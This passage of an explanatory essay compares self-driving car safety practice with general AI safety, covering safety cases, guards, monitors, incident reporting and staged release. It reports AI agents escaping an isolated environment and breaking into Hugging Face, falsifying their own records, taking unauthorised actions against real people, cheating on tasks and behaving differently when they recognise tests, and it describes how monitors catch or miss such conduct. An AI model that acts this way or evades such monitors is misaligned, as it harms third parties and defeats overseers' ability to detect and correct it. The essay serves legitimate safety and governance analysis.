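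Aviation regulators avoid this split. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the hazards depend on where and how the software runs. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), several of whom developed the AMLAS method, also start from the whole system in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). They treat the new hazards of frontier models as one part of a wider case about the system and the people around it. For the refund agent, such a case would start with the harms to customers, who could lose money or private data, and then examine the model's contribution to them.

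Most of the published work consists of sketches of safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute said it planned a series of them for models more advanced than those that existed at the time. Anthropic published sketches in 2024 and noted that a full case "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Ideally, a full case would end with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* presents a sketch about models that secretly pursue their own goals, and acknowledges that the sketch lacks details a strong case would need.

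### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases but uses too little of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step in that process. The frontier proposals mostly argue that a finished model has passed its tests.

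Feakins and colleagues would start much earlier. To keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, a developer would first look at what the training data contain. The developer would then train the model to refuse such requests, add further safeguards and record how much risk remains. A named person would have to accept that risk or pay for more work.

They also criticise some of the arguments themselves. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those tests are enough. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so the case might leave out psychological harm to many people from a model that flatters them.

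The criticism about development is convincing, but the alternative is also only a sketch, based on existing research rather than a complete assessment of one model. It also has a problem with the usual way of calculating risk, which is to multiply probability by severity. If the severity of human extinction is infinite, every probability above zero gives the same infinite risk, and the calculation can't show whether a safeguard has helped. Feakins and colleagues turn to the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That helps a developer decide when to stop adding safeguards, but it isn't enough to decide whether anyone should release the model.

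Part of the difficulty comes from the technology. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. The supplier may also update the model without telling the companies that use it. If the shop tests the model in March and the supplier changes it in April, the shop has evidence about a model it no longer uses. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for these situations, including one for updates. A template can remind the shop to repeat its tests, but the shop still has to find out that the model has changed.

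### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

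The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists fairly concrete guidelines, such as checking training tasks for ways to cheat, keeping records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. Because these measures apply during training, they partly answer the objection that safety cases start too late. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not earlier training or the model's later use.

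By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before its release to others. The company's advisory group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

No laboratory appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A framework is a plan for making decisions, but outsiders also need the argument behind a particular decision. Companies publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and the measures taken against them. These contain much of the evidence that a safety case would use, but they often don't explain why the company thought it was sufficient.

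*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* identifies motivated reasoning as a risk, one familiar from safety cases for cars. It also quotes Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Researchers can gain that benefit without publishing their safety cases, but outsiders can't check whether the researchers have gained it without seeing the cases.

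### Operating limits for an agent

A car's operational design domain lets developers argue that the car is safe on, say, dry streets in one city rather than on every road in the world. An AI agent could have similar limits on its tools, users and tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar idea, "viability domains", which are regions of operation in which a system stays safe, and they count a car's operational design domain as part of one. A nuclear plant's protection system can keep the reactor within such a region by measuring a few pressures, temperatures and flows, without a detailed model of the core.

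For the refund agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Self-driving taxi | Refund agent | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets of one city | The shop's order and payment systems | Satellite position; software permissions |
| People | Passengers with an account | Customers who have logged in | Account records |
| Size of action | At most 50 km/h | At most €100 per refund | Speed sensor; comparison of two numbers |
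| Conditions | No dense fog | Only requests about a past order | Interpretation of images or text |

Ordinary software can enforce the first three limits on the agent. If the agent has no tool for changing prices, it can't change them, however it interprets a customer's message. The last limit is much harder to enforce, because enforcing it requires working out what the customer means.

Fog detection is also imperfect, but its designers can describe fog in advance and measure visibility in metres. A customer can write about anything, in any language, and mix a refund request with a threat to sue or a question about medication. Adding one word can also reverse a request, from "refund the jacket" to "don't refund the jacket", whereas a slightly darker picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian.

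The shop could train a detector to recognise unfamiliar requests and send them to an employee. This would sometimes fail because, as the National Academies explain, networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. A detector that learned to separate refund requests from delivery questions may not have learned any features that distinguish an ordinary complaint from a message by someone in distress. Developers can reduce the problem with more varied training data, but they can't guarantee that the data contain every relevant difference.

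Long tasks add another difficulty, because each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

A written limit also works only if the agent follows it. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company decided not to release, would continue tasks without asking permission and sometimes reach for outside tools even if that might be unsafe. An instruction to stay within the task is therefore weaker than a permission that software enforces. OpenAI now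 says that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. That limit is easy to state, but the company has to keep testing whether its isolated systems enforce it.

Agents also need a fallback. The refund agent could stop and pass the case to an employee, much as a car pulls over. But if it stops after cancelling the order and before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. This is like a car stopping in a live lane, so the shop should design the task to make every possible stopping point acceptable.

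Strict limits suit the shop, but they remove much of what attracts other customers to a general model. A supplier that sells one model to a shop, a hospital and a software company can't set one list of tasks for all three, so each customer has to set its own limits, usually knowing less about the model than the supplier does.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI has also proposed limits based on how capable a model is, whatever its use. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The proof for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

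OpenAI wants to base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, predicting the next piece of text is as hard as choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't measure danger directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

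Feakins and colleagues compare the capability levels AI companies now use with the integrity levels used for car electronics, since both require stronger safeguards as the risk rises. But a car's integrity level comes from analysing a particular hazard under an industry standard, whereas each AI company has largely defined its own levels. Altman and Brockman's proposal for common standards would reduce that difference, though it leaves open who would enforce them.

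### Guards simpler than the AI

In a self-driving car, a runtime monitor can reject a learned planner's path and trigger an emergency manoeuvre. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same arrangement for general AI. They argue that nobody understands in detail how a large model works, so developers have to rely on testing it from outside, which gives very low confidence in it. Another part of the system must make up for that, and a monitor can do so when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

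The refund agent has to interpret a long complaint before it can decide what to pay. A guard on the payment system needs to check only that the order belongs to the customer, that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid, and that the day's refunds stay below €5,000. Engineers could write this guard in a few dozen lines of code and prove that it works. If every payment passes through the guard and the guard's records are correct, the shop can't lose more than €5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the agent does.

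The guard's rules can also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident was caused by a failure to verify that software met its requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Likewise, a refund guard that follows its rules perfectly would not help customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, because those rules don't include checking for unpaid refunds.

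Bloomfield and Rushby apply this lesson to "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal to combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification. They welcome its ambition but find that it addresses only three of the eight steps of conventional safety engineering. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking whether the requirements are right.

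No simple check exists for much of what general AI produces. The payment guard can't detect a misleading email from the agent to a customer, because judging whether an email is misleading takes nearly as much understanding as writing it. OpenAI therefore uses learned monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes one layer that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents that can read the full record. These monitors can judge far more than a simple guard can, but nobody can prove that they work, and they may miss the same problems as the model they check.

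Monitors for general AI also depend partly on the model's own account of what it is doing. OpenAI considers a model that intends to cheat easier to monitor if it writes this down in its reasoning. A car's monitor has a similar weakness when it gets its list of pedestrians from the same perception network the planner uses. OpenAI recommends hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, because training could otherwise reward reasoning that merely looks good, making the model's account less reliable.

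Monitors of AI agents often have more time to act than a car's monitor does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, during a real training run, a monitor detected an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm 3 minutes later.

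The September case is the stronger evidence, because the replay was an open-loop test on a case the engineers already knew, like Uber's simulation of its fatal crash with repaired software. But 15 minutes is acceptable only if the agent can't do serious harm in that time. The agent can email a customer's private data in less than a second, so the shop should check emails before they are sent.

### A proposal from control theory

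Checking each message separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human–AI Safety* that developers need to consider how a model's outputs and people's reactions affect each other over time. They propose adapting the safety filter from control engineering, which replaces a system's next action only if that action would leave the system unable to avoid a later failure.

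The Munich software for cars applies the same principle by accepting a path only if an emergency manoeuvre remains available. In the shop, a filter might detect that a customer is about to give up a valid claim because the agent's answers are unclear, and bring in an employee while the claim is still open. A filter that checked each message separately for errors might find none.

To apply the idea fully, engineers would need a model of how people may react to a chatbot's replies. The car's software can assume a top speed for pedestrians, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much one reply can change a person's beliefs or plans. If the filter allows for every conceivable reaction, it will block almost everything. Bajcsy and Fisac offer a research programme for this problem, but it is too early to treat it as a working guarantee for chatbots.

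### How driving differs

Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles mean roughly the same thing to the company and its critics. A count of tasks is a less clear measure for general AI, because a million tasks could be a million spelling corrections or a million medical questions.

Often there is no agreed right answer either. Lee and colleagues describe how developers then argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those. They apply their method to a government system that evaluates tenders. If experienced officials have always undervalued bids from small firms, a system that matches their scores would look safe by this measure while repeating their mistake.

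A car's physical limits also help its developers, because it occupies one place at a time and its speed caps the harm from one crash. A model's supplier can run thousands of copies at once, each connected to different tools. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. Cars in a fleet also share software and can repeat an error, as two Waymo cars did when they hit the same pickup, but each car can cause a crash only where it is.

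Crashes leave damage that somebody usually notices, but a person who makes a bad decision after a chatbot's wrong answer may never connect the two. Some driving errors are also easy to miss, and many of the known school-bus violations came to light only because the buses carried cameras. A shop that uses a chatbot can't record a customer's misunderstanding that way.

People also misuse general AI on purpose. A passenger in a self-driving taxi can't easily turn its planner into a weapon, but anyone with access to a capable model can ask for help with a cyberattack. Crash statistics are a poor guide to this risk because attackers look for whatever failure remains and then use it repeatedly. The National Academies report that on one standard image benchmark, even the most robust networks were correct on little more than 70 percent of deliberately altered pictures. The benchmark didn't test language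 models, but the result shows that a network with good average accuracy can still fail often under attack.

### When a model recognises a test

Even without an attacker, tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests without a failure. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for traffic deaths, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If people give the model 10 million such tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 of them.

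This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, but some models may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut in one in 100 real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 95 percent of tests. Its failure rate in tests would be 5 percent of 1 percent, or one in 2,000. The developer would underestimate the real failure rate by a factor of 20, and more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

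Car developers can check a simulator by showing a network real and simulated images of the same scene. Developers of an agent can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a study of this difference. But the comparison requires monitoring the agent in use, so it comes too late to prevent the first real failure.

OpenAI's guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but if developers count only the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, they will miss any in which it reacts to the same clues without mentioning them. A safety case that relies on test results should therefore include a separate claim, with evidence, that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

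### The case for transfer

Some differences from self-driving cars favour general AI. Nobody can undo a car crash, but the shop can hold each refund for a day and cancel the mistaken ones. Developers can also copy an agent and run it in isolation, and they can stop it without the danger of stranding a car in traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby stress this kind of recovery and recommend designing for it from the start, but note that some losses, such as leaked secrets, are permanent.

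Many uses of general AI are also much narrower than the models themselves. The refund agent has defined tools, known users and a limit on its payments, so the shop could adopt most of a car developer's practices with little change. The shop could list what might go wrong and put a guard on payments without understanding the network.

Part of the gap that the National Academies describe is that safety engineers start with hazards and requirements, while machine-learning developers start with data. Car developers haven't closed this gap completely, as their recalls show, but they have found ways to work with networks that nobody can fully specify. AI companies that train first and look for hazards afterwards could learn from that experience.

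For a model with unknown future uses, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest choosing representative applications and taking each through the full safety engineering process. A supplier might choose the refund agent, a medical adviser and a programming assistant. The exercise would show which facts about the model a shop or hospital needs from the supplier, such as how often it violates a limit. It wouldn't cover other uses, but it would be much more informative than a general statement that the model is safe.

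In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that aviation learned through accidents and urges AI developers to act now rather than wait for a catastrophe. His opinion is based on a different industry, and nobody has yet shown that safety cases reduce harm from general AI. But a payment limit or a simple guard costs little and works even if the safety case around it is wrong. The methods used for cars transfer least well to open-ended assistants with wide internet access, because developers can't list the hazards or check most outputs with simple software. For these assistants, the most dependable measure borrowed from cars may be to limit the tools they can use until there is better evidence.

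## Incident reports, investigations and staged release for general AI

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the harm it can do, but its developer still has to learn what goes wrong once people use it. Driverless-car companies report their crashes, recall faulty software and expand to new cities one at a time, and outsiders investigate some of the crashes. Some of each now happens with general AI, though AI companies often set the terms.

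### What developers must report

The Standing General Order makes driverless-car companies report a crash even if the damage is modest and nobody knows the cause. AI developers have a much narrower duty. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the legal definitions in the EU, California and New York. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force? |
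|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Largely postponed |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California, frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
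| New York, frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU has moved its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty for general-purpose models comes from a different part of the AI Act, Article 55. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes several ways New York's law differs from California's, including its shorter deadline.

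California's definition covers four kinds of event. In the first, someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, and causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

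The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how high this threshold is. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards at the time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below a billion dollars, only the deception clause could apply. Some of the agents falsified small parts of their own records, but the clause exempts evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, and the meaning of "materially increased" risk is open to dispute. By contrast, a driverless taxi company clearly has to file a report if its taxi hits a parked car and the airbags go off.

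These rules mostly don't cover near misses. If the shop's refund agent tries to email a customer's bank details to a stranger and a filter stops the message, the shop doesn't have to report it. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this as a precedent. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar proposal for the EU that would set up independent investigators and separate reporting from liability. People are more likely to report a mistake if the report can't be used to sue them.

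Automatic monitoring won't find everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

### A count needs a measure of use

A New York incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. None of these items measures how much people used the model. From 2027, California will publish only anonymised, combined figures each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Readers of those figures could not tell whether ten incidents came from one careless company or from ten careful ones with far more users.

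The same problem affects voluntary reports. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with 44 cases in which agents overstepped their tasks or deceived their operators. The count alone doesn't establish whether such behaviour is common. METR also reports that 16 percent of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Because this figure is a rate, it can be compared with the next model's.

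Choosing the denominator for an incident rate is harder for AI than for cars. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, and then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another case as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. But most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, so they are weak evidence of what a model does in a hacking test with a live internet connection. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because one of the four consisted of four separate runs against the same target.

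Sessions, agent hours and tool calls are the obvious substitutes for miles, and companies already log most of them. They can give opposite answers. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a version that takes more steps over each request:

| In one month | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid refunds | 20 | 30 |
| Sessions | 1 million | 1 million |
| Agent hours | 50,000 | 150,000 |
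| Tool calls | 4 million | 12 million |
| Wrong refunds per million sessions | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong refunds per 100,000 agent hours | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong refunds per million tool calls | 5 | 2.5 |

Per session the new version is half as bad again, and per hour or per tool call it is twice as good. The shop should trust the session figure here, since both versions did the same job and the new one merely took longer over it. A better measure still would be the number of refunds paid, because each payment is a chance to pay wrongly. This is like counting a driverless car's violations per stopped school bus. (With numbers this small, the rise from 20 to 30 could also be chance.)

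No single measure of use is enough for a general assistant. A developer could report the number of sessions for advice, payments for purchasing agents, and hours with internet access for agents that write software. The figures would also need a human benchmark, such as how often a shop's employees pay a refund by mistake.

Tests show how often a problem occurs, because the number of runs is known. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in July 2026, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent (95 percent interval roughly 11 to 35 percent). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual filters, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary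 use.

### Investigators with and without powers

US law lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, examine the vehicle and its records, and compel evidence by subpoena. The companies involved can supply engineers and submit comments, but the board decides what to investigate and what to publish. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing to an NTSB report on the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

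The investigators' access depended on OpenAI throughout. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigators could ask for data but not fetch it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important was redacted beyond what the report notes. METR took no fee but accepted free computing worth about $400,000.

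The agreement also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The NTSB learned most from the equivalent questions in Tempe. Its report found that Uber's design and management decisions, as well as the safety driver's actions, contributed to the crash. An inquiry into Tempe on METR's terms could have described only what the car did, second by second.

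METR also acknowledged that its staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, because the transcripts were so long. The model they used for this had itself taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the staff. METR did publish quickly, though, six weeks after the incident, while the NTSB's report on Tempe came out the year after the crash.

The right repair after a harmful action depends on why the model took it, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the action doesn't by itself show the reason. If the model misunderstood its instructions, a simple filter may be enough, but a model that is trying to defeat its developer's controls would find a way round the filter.

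To study causes, AI investigators can put the same model back at the same moment, change one fact and run it again, which isn't possible with a human driver. Anthropic did this with a case in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Inserting a warning about real people before the attack reduced how often the model started it, from 83 to 13 percent of runs, Infobae reports. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 percent of runs, or 5 percent with explicit evidence that its targets were real. So a warning helps mainly if it comes early, and investigators couldn't have learned this from the original transcript alone.

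Investigators need access to the model itself. METR couldn't query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Shutting it down was sensible, but investigators of a car crash would expect to examine the car. A law on AI investigations could require developers to preserve the model and its records, and to let investigators run it in isolation.

Later agreements have been more generous. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period in question, and employees may share confidential information. The terms for reviews of Anthropic's risk reports changed within weeks. Anthropic had the right to veto the findings in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),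 published in October, though it didn't ask for any redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

These are improvements, but a company can still decline to invite outside investigators. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI didn't disclose until Reuters did. METR stands by the conclusions of its August report, but admits that while drafting it, it considered whether a harsh account would discourage companies from inviting investigators again. The NTSB doesn't have to consider this because it can investigate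 without an invitation.

Companies' first accounts of incidents also need checking. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should have made weaker claims about what the models believed.

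### Recalling a model

A vehicle recall names the affected vehicles, the defect and the remedy, and NHTSA can later ask whether the remedy worked, as it did with Waymo and school buses. A notice for the refund agent might read: "Version 4, in use from 3 March to 10 April, may pay a refund twice if the customer opens a second chat. From 11 April, the payment software rejects a second refund for the same order." The later check would be to count double payments per 10,000 refunds over the following two months.

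That repair is easy to verify because it is outside the model. If the supplier retrains the model instead, the retrained model may also behave differently in other ways, so the shop has to repeat its tests.

The closest thing to a published proof of repair is Anthropic's September assessment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the problem is far from repaired. The result is also hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause, although extra alignment training seemed to help.

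Anthropic also ran its monitors on the old incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

The calculation used for traffic deaths implies that a developer would need about 30,000 realistic runs without a failure to show that a repaired fault now occurs less than once in 10,000 runs.

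### Opening the next stage

After Phoenix, Waymo opened its service in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. In California, state agencies decide whether paid driverless rides may begin, but in states that require no permit, the company decides. The natural evidence for expanding to a new city is the crash record in the earlier cities and supervised driving in the new one. Outsiders can check little of this evidence, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the current data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

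AI developers limit who may use a model rather than where. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic offered Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June the US government imposed export controls on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved American organisations and to Fable 5 more widely.

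So both a company and a government have held back a model, in each case because of what it could do. A staged release also needs a rule for moving forward. The shop could write one for its refund agent:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence that opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds for an employee to approve | 3,000 drafts without a serious mistake |
| 2 | Pay up to €20 to one customer in twenty | 30,000 refunds without a serious mistake, and a successful drill in stopping the agent |
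| 3 | Pay up to €100 to anyone | None, but a set number of mistakes sends it back to stage 2 |

Someone outside the team that built the agent should decide whether it has met the conditions, and for a frontier model, that person would ideally be outside the company.

A good record at one stage of release can be a poor guide to the next. Fraudsters have little reason to target a refund agent while an employee approves every refund, but many may try once the agent issues refunds without approval. The security teams that first received Mythos Preview weren't representative of the people who would misuse it. When a self-driving car moves to a new city, the roads and local drivers change, but the move doesn't usually expose it to people who are trying to make it crash.

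A staged release plan needs to start before the first customers get access, because testing can be dangerous too. Uber's car killed a pedestrian during testing, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened in tests.

### Cummings's five lessons

In 2023, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons for AI from self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The article was pessimistic, and some of it has held up better than the rest.

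She argued that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors. Waymo's school-bus fault is a clear example, as are Anthropic's incidents, in which somebody had mistakenly left an internet connection open. She also doubted that the cars would be safer than people, but Waymo's crash record is now evidence against this, since its cars have had fewer of the new errors than there were of the old ones.

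Her second lesson, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, looks right. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The numbers she gave in support are weaker. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but the IIHS study found no such excess for Waymo. She also cited 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no reason, and at least 25 deaths linked to automotive AI, including driver assistance. Without the number of miles driven, those counts can't show how dangerous the systems were.

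Cummings was too sweeping in writing that neural networks can't exercise judgement under uncertainty and that language models can't assess whether their own estimates are good enough. One of Anthropic's research models tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real. It first drew the wrong conclusion, then corrected itself and stopped its attack, although it carried on in most reruns. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of evidence from its incident, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that was attacking it. The model had the ability but failed to use it when the answer would have ended its task. That may be more worrying than a lack of ability, because a more capable model could still fail in the same way.

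Cummings warned that models go out of date as streets and vehicles change. Her example was Cruise's collision with a bus, which she attributed to a model based on the dimensions of a normal bus. According to Cruise's recall report, the cause was instead a prediction about the bus's hidden front section. Her warning still holds, although updates introduced both that fault and Waymo's school-bus fault. In a later set of slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she still calls maintenance key and adds that generative AI should never be in safety-critical systems, though some developers build driving planners on language models.

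Her last lesson was that AI affects the whole system around it. She described 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection and jammed a street. The Hugging Face incident supports this lesson more strongly than any of her examples. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, so testing one agent at a time would have missed much of the danger.

Cummings concluded from all this that regulators should set operating boundaries and issue permits, and that companies shouldn't police themselves. One company's good crash record doesn't refute her, because confirming that record took public crash reports and an outside study.

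### Faster releases, copied weights and worldwide use

Borrowing these practices can still be useful when models are replaced quickly, because the same faults tend to reappear. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, so an eight-week inquiry may end after the model it concerns has been replaced. But Mythos 5.1 still took the harmful action in about three runs out of ten, and Anthropic now uses a similar exercise to test models before release. A popular model may also do millions of tasks in a day, so its developer can measure even a rare failure quickly, provided that somebody recognises the failures. A driverless fleet may need more than a year of driving to measure its rarest crashes.

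Copied weights are a more serious difficulty. A developer can replace a model that runs on its own computers or withdraw it, as Anthropic's suspension in June shows. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a faulty version and remove its safeguards. A defect notice would still help users who want to fix the problem, as security notices do for ordinary software, but it wouldn't stop others from using the faulty version. Because nobody can reverse publication, it should wait until there is evidence from every reversible stage.

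A driverless taxi service can also confine its mistakes to one city, while a model can reach users in most countries on the day of its release. Developers can instead stage a release by tool, payment size or number of users, and those limits work across borders. Incident reports are harder to share across borders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades reporting systems partly on whether they have formal arrangements for sharing incident information and whether they cover near misses. A regulator elsewhere could learn from California's combined yearly figures that something had gone wrong, but not which model to check.
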